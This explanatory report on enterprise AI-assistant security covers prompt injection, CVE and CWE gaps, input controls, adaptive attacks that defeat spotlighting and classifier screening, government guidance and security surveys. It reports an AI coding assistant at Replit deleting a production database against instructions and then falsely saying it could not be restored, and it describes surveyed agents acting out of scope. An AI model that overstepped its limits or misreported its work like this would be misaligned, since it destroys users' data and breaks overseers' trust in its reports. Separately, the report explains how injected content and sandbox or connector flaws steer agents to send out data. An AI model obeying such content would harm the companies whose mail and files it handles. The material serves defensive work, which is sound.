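CVE numbers identify flaws in products. The property manager's assistant, which reads a public mailbox and can send email, may contain no flaw. The company chose the mailbox, the permission and the approval setting, and each is a normal use of the product. The workflows that Aikido found in its PromptPwnd research may also involve no product flaw, because each company had written its own workflow files. A scanner can confirm that the agent in such a workflow is the newest version without detecting that any stranger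 can start the workflow.

In a 2025 incident at Replit, a coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that nobody could restore it, according to Help Net Security's account of OWASP's research. No outsider was involved, but an attacker would have had to add little, because anyone who could inject content into the assistant's input would have had the same permissions to work with.

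Suppliers can also decide that a finding isn't a flaw in their product. The clearest documented case so far is Sentry's refusal to change its platform in response to agentjacking, in which strangers submit false error reports. Sentry was refusing a redesign rather than a CVE number, but its position leaves little to put in a CVE record, because if the product is meant to accept strangers' reports, every version is affected and no version fixes it. Friendly Fire, the attack hidden in a library that agents were asked to review, also fell outside both suppliers' disclosure policies.

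Many large suppliers assign the CVE numbers for their own products, so the company that decides whether something is a flaw usually also decides first whether it gets a number. Researchers can dispute that decision with the CVE Program. This arrangement makes sense for ordinary software, where the supplier knows the code best. It works less well when the disagreement is about who should carry a risk, because the supplier has an interest in the answer.

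Microsoft's promise to disclose flaws in its cloud services also covers only critical ones. It may fix a less severe flaw in Copilot without publishing anything, and customers would then have no reason to search their logs for signs that attackers had already exploited it.

The CVE system doesn't cover agents that a company builds for itself, because CVE numbers are for products that other people can obtain. The libraries inside an in-house agent do have CVE records, and a scanner should check them. But nobody outside the company will publish a warning about the agent's system instructions or the account it runs under.

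### When a repair is hard to verify

Engineers who repair the Cursor flaw can write a test that always fails before the repair and always passes after it. No such test exists for a repair that makes a model less likely to follow injected content. If an email containing injected instructions worked once in ten attempts before the repair, a customer who tries it once afterwards will probably see it fail even if the supplier changed nothing.

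The number of retests a customer needs depends on how often the attack worked before the fix. Assuming independent attempts, the table shows how many times in a row the attack must fail before the chance of seeing that run with an ineffective fix is 5 per cent or less.

| Success rate before the repair | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

A fix is therefore harder to check when researchers publish an attack without its success rate. A customer who wants to retest Friendly Fire, for example, would first have to measure the rate on an old version, which is impossible with a hosted assistant because the old version no longer exists.

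Even 598 failures would show only that this text works less often than it did, so a retest also needs new wordings, as Måløy's attack showed. It also matters where an attempt fails. If Copilot still puts the data into a link but the browser refuses to load it, the fix to the outbound channel worked, but the model is as easy to steer as before.

### OWASP's advisory counts

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories (57), followed by Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11).

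A project gets more advisories if many researchers examine it, if it is older, or if its maintainers publish every flaw they fix, so this list does not show which agents are the most dangerous. A project with none may be secure, or it may have nobody who looks for flaws or writes them up. The totals also mix injected-content flaws with ordinary programming errors, and they depend on whether someone counts advisories or CVEs. Cyber Security News credits Cline with 11 published CVEs, but a maintainer can publish an advisory without requesting a CVE.

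For a buyer, the contents of the advisories are more useful than their number. They show how long the maintainers took to repair a flaw, whether they named the affected versions, and whether the same control keeps failing. A customer can check this in Claude Code's 22 advisories, but not for a competitor that has none listed.

Frequent releases cause a more practical difficulty. Seven of the projects ship updates at least daily, and the fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one every eight hours. At that pace, a company that scans its software once a week could fall 21 releases behind between scans. OWASP's report notes that software composition analysis, which lists the libraries in a program and checks them for known flaws, was not designed for such frequent releases.

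Updating quickly has risks of its own. In March 2026, an attacker published two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. They were available for about three hours, and people downloaded them nearly 47,000 times. A weekly scan would almost certainly not have run in that time. Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have avoided the backdoor, but it also delays urgent fixes. A workable compromise is to delay routine releases and install security releases once somebody has read the advisory.

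A delay doesn't help against patient attackers. The developer of the malicious connector postmark-mcp published 15 clean versions before adding a line that sent data out. Anyone who had reviewed a clean version and then allowed automatic updates would have installed the malicious one. For connectors with access to mail, a company should approve each version separately.

### What patching and network limits still achieve

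Vulnerability management still helps against injected content. Most of the attacks on Copilot and Cursor needed a conventional flaw even after the model had followed the attacker's instructions, and repairing that flaw blocks the route however the instructions are worded. For example, Microsoft could repair the path traversal behind ChatMate without predicting what later malicious documents would contain.

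ChatMate is also a reason to limit network access at every layer. Copilot's sandbox had no internet access, but the attacker connected through the server underneath it, which did. Ori Lahav, the Rubrik researcher who presented the attack, said the sandbox had exposed more to attack than necessary. A company that runs its own agents in containers can restrict outgoing traffic from both the containers and the servers. An attacker who escaped a container would then control the machine but have no easy way to send data out.

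The connectors need patching as well. CVE-2025-6514, a flaw with a score of 9.6 in widely used MCP software, allowed attackers to run code remotely. CVE-2025-59532 allowed the Codex agent's own output to change the boundary of its sandbox. An auditor may check every permission on a laptop and still miss a flaw in the software that enforces them. Version scans take little effort compared with planting test files, so it makes sense to run them first and fix any flaws before testing the assistant.

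Least privilege still limits the damage when no patch exists. But office assistants are useful largely because they can open many files, and deciding which files to restrict takes judgement about each job, which a scanner can't provide.

### A weakness class for prompts

CWE, the list of weakness classes, added an entry for prompt injection in 2024, CWE-1427 ("Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting"). If suppliers used it consistently, a security team could search for every known flaw of this kind and see which products keep having them.

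CVE records don't consistently use CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, so a search for it would miss both EchoLeak and the Cursor flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an older copy of the EchoLeak record, lists CWE-77, the class for command injection. The current record lists CWE-74, a broader class that covers injection of any type. The Cursor record mentions prompt injection in its description, but none of its six weakness classes is specific to prompts.

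The choice of class is easy to defend for Cursor, whose developers fixed the command check and not the prompt. But a record can have several classes, so adding one more would lose nothing. A bigger problem is the entry's name. "Improper neutralization" suggests that the input can be properly neutralised, as it can for SQL injection. No supplier has found a way to do this for prompts, and a developer who looks up the class could wrongly conclude that better filtering will solve the problem.

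Better classification would make published flaws easier to find. It would do nothing for configurations, because they have no record to classify.

### A score for agents

OWASP is also working on AI VSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. According to OWASP (2025), Michael Bargury of Zenity helps lead the project. The case for a separate score is strong, because CVSS has fields for the privileges and user interaction an attack requires but none for whether an agent acts without approval, which tools it has, or how often an attack works.

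Those answers differ between customers, so it is hard for any published score to fit them all. A supplier could score its default configuration or the worst case, but either could be far from what a particular company runs. CVSS therefore includes optional environmental values that customers fill in themselves. For example, the Cursor flaw has a score of 9.8. If a company runs the agent on a laptop in a disposable sandbox with no credentials, and lowers the three impact values from high to low, the score falls to 7.3.

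An agent score could work the same way if customers had the inventory and configuration data to fill it in. But a company with that data can already describe the exposure path in a sentence, which is more useful than a number to the person who has to close that path. The score would mainly help rank many findings. It should keep the attack success rate separate from the possible damage, because AIRQ showed how easily a combined score can give a better label to the agent that could do more harm.

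### Putting a configuration finding in the risk register

A company doesn't have to wait for either remedy. Most already keep a risk register, a list of known risks with a person responsible for each, and a configuration finding fits there without a CVE number. The property manager's test, in which the assistant tried to send a note in four of 60 runs and only the approval prompt stopped it, might produce this entry:

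| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Internal number, linked to the test report |
| Risk | Anyone who emails the enquiries address may be able to send mail from an employee's account |
| Owner | Head of lettings, who decides how the mailbox and assistant are used |
| Interim measure | Administrator locks the approval prompt on today |
| Repair | Administrator limits the assistant's recipients to existing tenants and contractors |
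| Deadline | 14 days |
| Proof of repair | Test account tries to send to a new outside address, and the mail system refuses |
| Remaining risk | An outsider could still cause mail to go to a tenant; owner accepts this for six months |
| Reopen if | Anyone changes the connectors, permissions, recipient list or approval setting |

The owner of the entry should be someone who can give up a feature. A security analyst who owns it can only send reminders to the department that wants the assistant to keep sending mail. The administrator makes the change, but the head of lettings has to accept that employees will write to new enquirers themselves.

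The deadline can follow the criteria that US federal agencies use for ordinary flaws. The company has reason to act quickly because the mailbox is open to the public and an attacker could automate the emails. Two weeks is still reasonable because nobody is known to have exploited the path and the approval prompt is working. If the test had found the prompt switched off, the company should have removed the assistant's permission to send mail the same day.

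Because the mail system enforces the recipient limit, a single refused message is good evidence that the repair works, and the company can close the entry without 149 more runs. A scanner reopens a finding when an old version reappears, but no tool will detect a new address on the list of permitted recipients, so the company also needs a calendar reminder to check the list.

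## Input controls and the standards that ask for them

The property manager is addressing its finding by limiting whom the assistant can email. It could also use input controls, which restrict what text reaches the model or what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's text. Several government bodies now recommend these controls.

### Five controls and how to check them

| Control | What the software does | Effect | Evidence that it works |
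|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting sources | Keeps outsiders' text out of the model's input | Closes the exposure path | An invented fact sent from an outside account never reaches an answer or the retrieval log |
| Stripping hidden text | Removes text that a person would not see | Lowers the chance of obedience | The extracted text matches what the screen shows |
| Marking | Labels retrieved text as untrusted | Lowers the chance of obedience | Attack success rate with and without the marks |
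| Screening | Withholds text that a classifier rates as suspicious | Lowers the chance of obedience | Share of planted test files withheld, and share of ordinary mail withheld by mistake |
| Withdrawing tools | Disables certain actions once the session contains untrusted text | Limits the damage | After opening an outside message, the assistant can't send mail even when the user asks |

**Restricting sources** blocks text before retrieval, usually by filtering on the sender, folder or file owner. The model never receives the blocked text, so it doesn't matter how readily it follows injected instructions. An auditor needs to test each route only once, as with the limits on a developer's laptop. The filter fails when outside text reaches a permitted source, for instance when an employee saves a supplier's attachment in a permitted folder. The property manager can't use this control on its enquiries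 mailbox because the mailbox is meant to receive messages from strangers.

**Stripping hidden text** mainly ensures that a person checking a file sees the same words that the assistant receives. A tester can check this by putting a different harmless code word in each place that people rarely look, such as speaker notes, comments and hidden rows, and seeing which ones reach the model. Stripping can also remove useful text, such as the image descriptions that blind employees rely on. It does not remove instructions in plain view, so it probably would not have stopped the EchoLeak email, which was ordinary text addressed to the employee.

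**Marking** means putting delimiters around retrieved text or altering it in a recognisable way, and using the system instructions to have the model treat the marked text as data. David C lists this under the heading "Make it harder" and cites Microsoft research on several ways to do it. A developer can confirm that the marks are present by inspecting the model's input, but has to run a test to find out whether the model treats the marked text as data.

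**Screening** uses a classifier, often a small language model, to score each text, and the software withholds any text that scores above a threshold set by the company or its supplier. In an invented example, a mailbox receives 10,000 outside messages a month, ten of which contain injected instructions. The classifier catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent messages, so somebody has to review about 109 withheld messages to find nine attacks. Injected messages are rare in most mailboxes, so false alarms will usually outnumber them. David C also warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

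**Withdrawing tools** requires the software to track whether the current session has included any text an outsider could have written. If it has, the software blocks certain tool calls or requires a person to approve them. This implements the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A tester can check the control without injected content by having the assistant open a harmless outside message and then asking it to send an email.

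The software has to keep the untrusted label on text that the assistant moves or summarises. Otherwise, if the assistant saves a summary of a stranger's email and a later session reads it as an internal file, the assistant regains access to the tools that the label had blocked. The software also has to treat links and images as tools, because EchoLeak sent data out through an image. These controls don't protect the answer itself, so injected text could still halve the figures in a report.

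Withdrawing tools also has a drawback, because an employee who starts the day by asking for a summary of new mail couldn't then ask the assistant to send anything in the same session. This seems bearable for the property manager, since the assistant could draft replies to enquirers and employees could send them from the mail program.

### Adaptive attackers against marking and screening

Marking and screening both did badly in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaking or prompt injection, adapting its methods to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

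| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% |
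| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |

The success rate of fixed attacks had been as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and was 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. A company that tested these defences only with a fixed set of files would have concluded that they worked.

More than 500 participants in an online competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants together beat every one, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem either.

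These rates come from an attacker who kept revising the text in search of a version that worked, so they don't mean that 95 out of 100 injected emails get past a marked input. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence with its own original test procedure, which makes the rates a poor basis for ranking products. Against the classifiers, the automated attacker could see the confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger who emails a company normally can't.

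Keeping a defence secret may not help much. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls in both runs. The attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know about this design and 95 per cent when the attacker did.

### What a partial filter is still worth

Defenders reply that a filter doesn't have to stop everyone. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, describing classifiers as limited but useful because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Their results also can't refute the argument that filters force attackers to use more resources. They deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take.

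If one injected email in ten works, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to succeed. If a classifier then stops nine out of ten of the emails that would have worked, the average rises to 100. That is a significant setback for an attacker who sends the same text to thousands of companies, but one who makes 200 independent attempts on a single company still has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

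Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen show a similar limit. Even with safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts was more likely than not to succeed. The reduction that pikit's developers measured came from tests with fixed texts, so it is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts.

David C expects attackers to need several tries and suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. A filter is therefore more useful if somebody reads its log. But the target's security team sees none of the failures if the attacker rehearses on a separate account, as the Copilot case showed. Once the attacker finds a text that works, they can try it on every customer with the same product, which takes less effort per target.

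A company's own restrictions are harder to practise attacks against than screening is, because an outsider can't buy a copy of them. The property manager's recipient list also still applies when the assistant obeys an injected instruction, so better wording doesn't help an attacker get past it. Screening is worth switching on, but the risk register shouldn't list it as the fix for a path with serious consequences.

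### What NIST had published by December 2026

Many organisations choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Its entries are general, so NIST also supports overlays, which adapt them to a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay selects controls, changes or explains them where necessary, and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open.

In a concept paper on 14 August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI. They are for generative AI such as assistants, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov, the paper's example of an agent is an office copilot that can create calendar entries.

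On 2 December 2026, NIST's web page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) project still offered no overlay for assistants or agents. It listed the concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. The most visible change since January came in October, when NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) because an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

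In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish the series in this order:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI |
| IR 8605C | AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Single and multiple agents |

Drafts of the overview and the predictive volume were due by the end of June 2026. Neither was on the project page in December, so the timetable seems to have slipped. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, resources permitting, with agents last. A supplier who claimed in December 2026 that its assistant complied with NIST's AI overlays could not have been referring to a published overlay for assistants.

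The predictive outline gives some idea of what may follow. It is written for organisations that already apply the catalogue's controls for moderate-impact systems, and it adds advice specific to AI. Its 11 sample controls include least privilege, prevention of data exfiltration and real-time monitoring, all of which would also help with an agent. One of its two use cases is a system that scores applicants' CVs, much like David C's example. But a predictive model doesn't call tools, so advice written for it would leave out much of what makes an agent dangerous.

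NIST assumes that the controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software" (slide in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2025). This is right for permissions, logs and network limits, which a company can apply to an assistant without waiting for an overlay. It is much less convincing for the control that deals with input.

### SI-10 and a stranger's email

That control, SI-10 (information input validation), requires an organisation to check the validity of the inputs it has specified. Open Security Architecture's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* reproduces the text, including NIST's example of a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100, where the system rejects "387" and "abc" as invalid. According to NIST's guidance, screening input before it reaches an interpreter prevents the system from treating it as a command.

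Parts of an email fit this model well, because software can check the sender's domain, attachment type, size and character set and reject anything outside the permitted values. The wording doesn't fit, because enquiries are themselves requests, so no rule can define a valid enquiry in a way that excludes requests. In the example of the thank-you note, both the stranger's message and the request in it were valid English of normal length.

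SI-10 also has six enhancements, optional additions to the basic control. They vary in how well they suit an assistant that reads free text:

| Enhancement | Where it fits | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual override | Recording who released a withheld message | The reviewer may miss the instruction too |
| 2. Review of errors | Checking withheld messages by a deadline | Messages that the filter missed produce no error |
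| 3. Predictable behaviour | The filter always quarantines what it rejects | The model may respond differently each time |
| 4. Timing | Cleaning an answer before the browser acts on it, which failed in SearchLeak | It has no bearing on the wording |
| 5. Trusted sources and approved formats | Folders and mailboxes closed to outsiders | Public mailboxes, and text that employees copy |
| 6. Injection prevention | Database queries and shell commands | Prompts |

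The sixth enhancement reads, in full, "Prevent untrusted data injections." A developer can meet this requirement for a database, but nobody can currently show that they have met it for a language model. NIST's outline for predictive AI proposes the basic control and the third and fifth enhancements, but not the sixth. The omission may not be significant, because NIST describes the list as incomplete.

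SI-10 is more useful for checking what the model sends to its tools. When the model calls the mail tool, it supplies a recipient's address, which is a short, structured input to the mail system. The property manager can define the valid values as the addresses of its tenants and contractors, and the mail system can reject all others, just as a field with a maximum of 100 would reject 387. Organisations can check payment amounts, file paths and the three labels in the courier company's workflow in the same way. SI-10 lets each organisation specify which inputs it will check, so an auditor should make sure that the list includes what the model sends to its tools as well as what people send to the model.

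An honest audit would record the body of an email as an exception. The entry could state that no validity test exists for free text, list the controls that limit what the assistant can do after reading the email, and give the date of the last test with planted files.

### What the agencies ask for

Government guidance written for AI goes further than SI-10, but it differs on where to put the effort. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is short and concentrates on prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers every kind of security risk from agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the NCSC and agencies from the US, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May.

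| | NCSC post | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | No specific request | A registry of agents, compared regularly with those actually running, and a registry of outside components |
| Testing | No specific request | Red-teaming, tests in a sandbox before release, regular reviews by third parties |
| Logging | Enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly the model's full input and output and its tool calls | All agent operations, including what the agent retrieved, in logs it can't alter |
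| Limits on action | Safeguards outside the model, and privileges that match those of the text's author | Least privilege, short-lived credentials, human approval for high-impact actions |
| Input controls | Marking can help; distrust products that claim to stop prompt injection | Validation, sanitisation and injection filters, which "can partially mitigate" common risks |

The joint guidance is closer to a full programme, but its registries record agents and components, not who can write to the sources those agents read. A company could keep the registries as advised and still not know that its assistant reads a public mailbox. The recommended log of retrieved information would show this only after the assistant had read the mail.

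ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend that agents consider how far to trust a source when making decisions. This leaves the judgement to the agent, which is what injected content is meant to mislead. David C instead puts that judgement in ordinary software, which is easier to test and harder to manipulate. The joint guidance suggests a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy, although NVIDIA's testers bypassed a second model of that kind.

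The six agencies give better advice on approval. They say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's consent. The automatic approval modes in Claude Code and Codex are hard to reconcile with this, because a classifier decides case by case whether to involve the user. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out an office assistant with access to an employee's whole mailbox.

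David C describes his steps as aligned with TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI. The joint guidance lists a European Standard with the same title, EN 304 223, as further reading. Alignment means the advice is compatible with the standard, not that following a blog post satisfies it. A buyer whose supplier claims to meet the standard should ask which edition was used, who assessed compliance and what evidence supports each requirement, particularly on inventory, testing and logging.

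NIST has moved faster on advice about agents' identities than on its overlays. It published ten principles on 27 October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles would give each agent its own identity, keep its access minimal and temporary, and separate what it may do from what it decides to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle. NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued incident practices that month, but these are for developers who train and evaluate frontier models, so they offer little to a company that only uses an assistant (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

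### Which of these are binding

The NCSC post and the joint guidance make non-binding recommendations. NIST's outline is a discussion draft, and its identity principles are a starting point for further work. An ETSI standard binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, and their cloud suppliers meet it through FedRAMP. At its high-security level, FedRAMP adds a requirement to SI-10 to "validate all information inputs and document any exceptions", according to Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)*. A supplier offering an assistant at this level would therefore need a documented exception for free text, and a federal customer could ask to see it.

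State rules can extend the catalogue further. Tarleton State University's *SI-10* gives 20 July 2023 as Texas's deadline for the control. The university's version calls for system owners to check character sets, lengths and ranges, and to screen inputs so that no interpreter mistakes them for commands. An administrator there could run every listed check on an email assistant's input without making the assistant any harder to steer with injected content.

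Regulators and plaintiffs could also come to treat voluntary documents as a benchmark for reasonable care. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* makes this point about NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a non-binding draft that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The joint guidance might be used in the same way after a breach, since six agencies put their names to it.

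A customer can bind a supplier to any of these controls by writing them into the contract. No supplier can keep a promise to prevent prompt injection, but clauses on actions and records are easier to enforce than any others. For example, a supplier can agree to log every item the assistant retrieves, or to block sending once a session contains outside mail, and the customer can check both in an afternoon.

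## What surveys say security teams do

Most of the evidence on what organisations do about their AI assistants comes from surveys of security staff, whereas standards and government guidance describe what organisations should do. Few of the survey questions concern injected content, and companies that sell AI security products paid for many of the surveys.

### The AI Security Decisions Report

One of the more independent surveys is the AI Security Decisions Report, published in September 2026 by Lenny Zeltser, a faculty fellow at the security training organisation SANS, and Sounil Yu, a security specialist. Over 300 security professionals took part. GlobeNewswire's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) describes a questionnaire of ten questions that took about five minutes. The listed topics, which do not include testing, are which AI assets an organisation counts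 as open to attack, which of them have at least one dedicated control, who makes the decisions, and where the controls come from.

Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. AI and cloud providers' built-in features came second, controls built in-house third, and products made specifically for AI security last. General-purpose tools can enforce permissions and network limits, but one that checks software versions won't detect that a stranger can write to a mailbox the assistant reads.

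Three kinds of asset were the least likely to have dedicated controls:

- the orchestration layer, which connects a model to its tools and data;
- runtime AI data, meaning prompts, retrieved content and memory;
- agent identities, the credentials an agent acts with.

Respondents most often named runtime AI data and agent identities as their biggest worries. Injected content would fall under runtime data, since a stranger's email becomes runtime data as soon as an assistant retrieves it. *AI Defense Matrix* (Zeltser and Yu, 2026), the planning grid behind the survey, suggests controls such as watching for tampering with memory and isolating the sources an assistant retrieves from.

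An asset without a dedicated control may still be protected. Zeltser defines a dedicated control as one set up specifically for that asset. The property manager's limit on email recipients might not count because it belongs to the mail system, even though it gives stronger protection than a screening classifier, which would count.

The survey also asked who was accountable. Central security leadership, usually the chief information security officer (CISO), had the main responsibility at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said responsibility was shared with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible. This last group was about twice as likely to have no dedicated control for any AI asset as those with an accountable CISO. But the group included only about 40 of the 300 respondents, and a company that takes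 AI security seriously would probably both appoint an owner and buy controls, so the comparison doesn't show that appointing an owner leads to having controls.

Anyone with the link could answer the survey anonymously. Zeltser asked readers to pass it to "a peer who owns AI security", which probably brought in organisations that pay more attention to the subject than most. If so, controls are rarer elsewhere than the report suggests. The survey could also understate how common controls are, since someone who has just discovered a gap at work has a good reason to respond.

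### Worry about data is not worry about injection

O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher, surveyed 209 security professionals in the same month, according to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). Only 11 per cent were worried about prompt injection, while 49 per cent said data leaking through commercial AI tools was a main concern.

This may not contradict the worry about runtime data, because that category also includes the prompts employees write. A security manager who fears that somebody will paste a customer list into a chatbot could choose "runtime AI data" in one survey and "data leakage" in the other. The AI Security Decisions Report therefore doesn't show how many teams worry about injected content in particular, and O'Reilly's figure suggests that it may be a small minority.

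Mike Loukides of O'Reilly considers 11 per cent low. He cites a study that found hidden text meant to trick AI systems in about 1 per cent of résumés. At that rate, an employer with 500 applicants would receive about five such résumés, although the figure doesn't show whether any assistant obeyed the hidden text.

### Out of scope is not the same as hijacked

The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 29 per cent had seen measurable impact from an agent's out-of-scope action and about 36 per cent had caught a near miss. EMA prepared its report for Cequence, which sells security for applications and agents.

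The 65 per cent can include incidents with no attacker, so it should not be read as a count of successful attacks. TechInformed describes the event as an agent acting outside its "intended scope or authorized access". The coding assistant that deleted a database at Replit would qualify, as would an agent that misunderstood a request and edited the wrong file.

The count can also miss hijacked agents. In the thank-you note example, the assistant had permission to send mail and used it. If the company defined the assistant's scope by its permissions, following the stranger's instruction would have been within scope. EMA's report doesn't break down the impacts by type or severity, so readers can't tell from it how many incidents involved injected content.

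Just over a third of respondents knew of no out-of-scope action. Some of them may have been unable to find one, because 46 per cent of all respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of a particular agent's actions over the previous 30 days.

Other surveys count different events. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran one for the agent security firm Zenity and another for Token Security, which sells identity security for agents. Help Net Security's *Companies built AI into core systems before figuring out how to govern* (2026) reports that Check Point, a network security supplier, included misuse by employees and AI-written phishing in its count.

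| Survey | Event | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence | Agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Security incident related to an agent | Nearly half |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Agent incident | 65% |
| Check Point | Any AI-related security incident, including unapproved use and phishing | More than half |

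The two 65 per cent figures do not confirm each other, because the respondents answered different questions. Even within the Zenity survey, the results vary widely depending on which event is counted. Nearly half of the organisations reported an incident, while Zenity's chief executive, quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, called scope violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations".

### Inventories and approved lists

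EMA also found that 14 per cent of organisations let agents connect to outside tools and data through MCP without restriction, according to the announcement reproduced by Global Security Mag. Most of the others limit connections to an approved list, and 49 per cent of those with a list have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it. At most about 42 per cent of the whole sample therefore has such a team (49 per cent of the remaining 86 per cent).

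Auditing the list is worthwhile because a team that reviewed every new version could have caught the line that turned postmark-mcp malicious. But SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that a quarter of the organisations use agents for customer support. An approved connector to the ticket queue would pass the audit, even though customers write the tickets and could put injected instructions in them.

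The survey's figure for agent inventories looks worse than the underlying answers. Mascellino reports that 47 per cent lack a reliable inventory. In SecurityInfoWatch's breakdown, 53 per cent have an automated central inventory, 18 per cent keep one by hand and 28 per cent have only partial visibility. A company that carefully tracks its eight agents in a spreadsheet would therefore count as lacking a reliable inventory.

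Other surveys gave much worse results. Only 5 per cent of Check Point's respondents reported visibility into the AI tools in use. NetFoundry, which sells secure network access for AI systems and other machines, found that nearly all organisations lacked visibility into their AI deployments and more than a third struggled to monitor agents' activity (Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits*). "Visibility" could mean knowing that an agent exists, seeing its actions or tracing the data it handles. A company might do only the first, so these results are compatible with EMA's 53 per cent.

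IANS, a security research and advisory firm, surveyed 113 CISOs for *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026). It found that 60 per cent keep a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23 per cent periodically audit or recertify their AI inventory.

Abandoned projects can also leave credentials behind. EMA's sponsor, Cequence Security, reports in *New Cequence & EMA Research* that companies have paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31 per cent of agent pilots. This is wrong, or at least badly worded. According to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that never reached production, and 31 per cent of respondents gave one of those answers. The figure is therefore a share of respondents, not of pilots. A company should still look for leftover accounts, but it can't use this figure to estimate how many it will find.

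### How many organisations test their assistants

The answer can be anything from 16 to 64 per cent, depending on the question.

The highest figure is from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), in which 64 per cent of organisations said they assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. The 64 per cent is made up of 40 per cent that reported periodic reviews and 24 per cent that reported a one-time assessment.

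The rise is too large to be chance, but some of it may reflect differences in who answered the two surveys. The newer one had 804 qualified participants, including academics and people from civil society as well as executives, while the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321. The newer answers date from August to October 2025, before many of the attacks on Copilot and coding agents became public.

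The World Economic Forum asked whether an organisation has "a process in place" to assess AI tools. A company can truthfully answer yes if it sends each supplier a questionnaire, even if it has never tested whether injected content can steer its assistants. The question also doesn't cover retesting after deployment.

IANS (2026) reports that 29 per cent of organisations have done adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. With 113 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 21 to 38 per cent, assuming a random sample of CISOs. SandboxAQ, another security company, surveyed more than 100 security leaders in 2025 and found that 28 per cent had conducted a "full AI-specific security assessment" (BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025)).

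| Survey | What organisations reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | A process to assess AI tools' security before deployment | 64% |
| IANS | Having conducted adversarial testing of AI systems | 29% |
| SandboxAQ | Having conducted a full AI-specific security assessment | 28% |
| IANS | Using AI-specific red-teaming and adversarial testing as a control | 16% |

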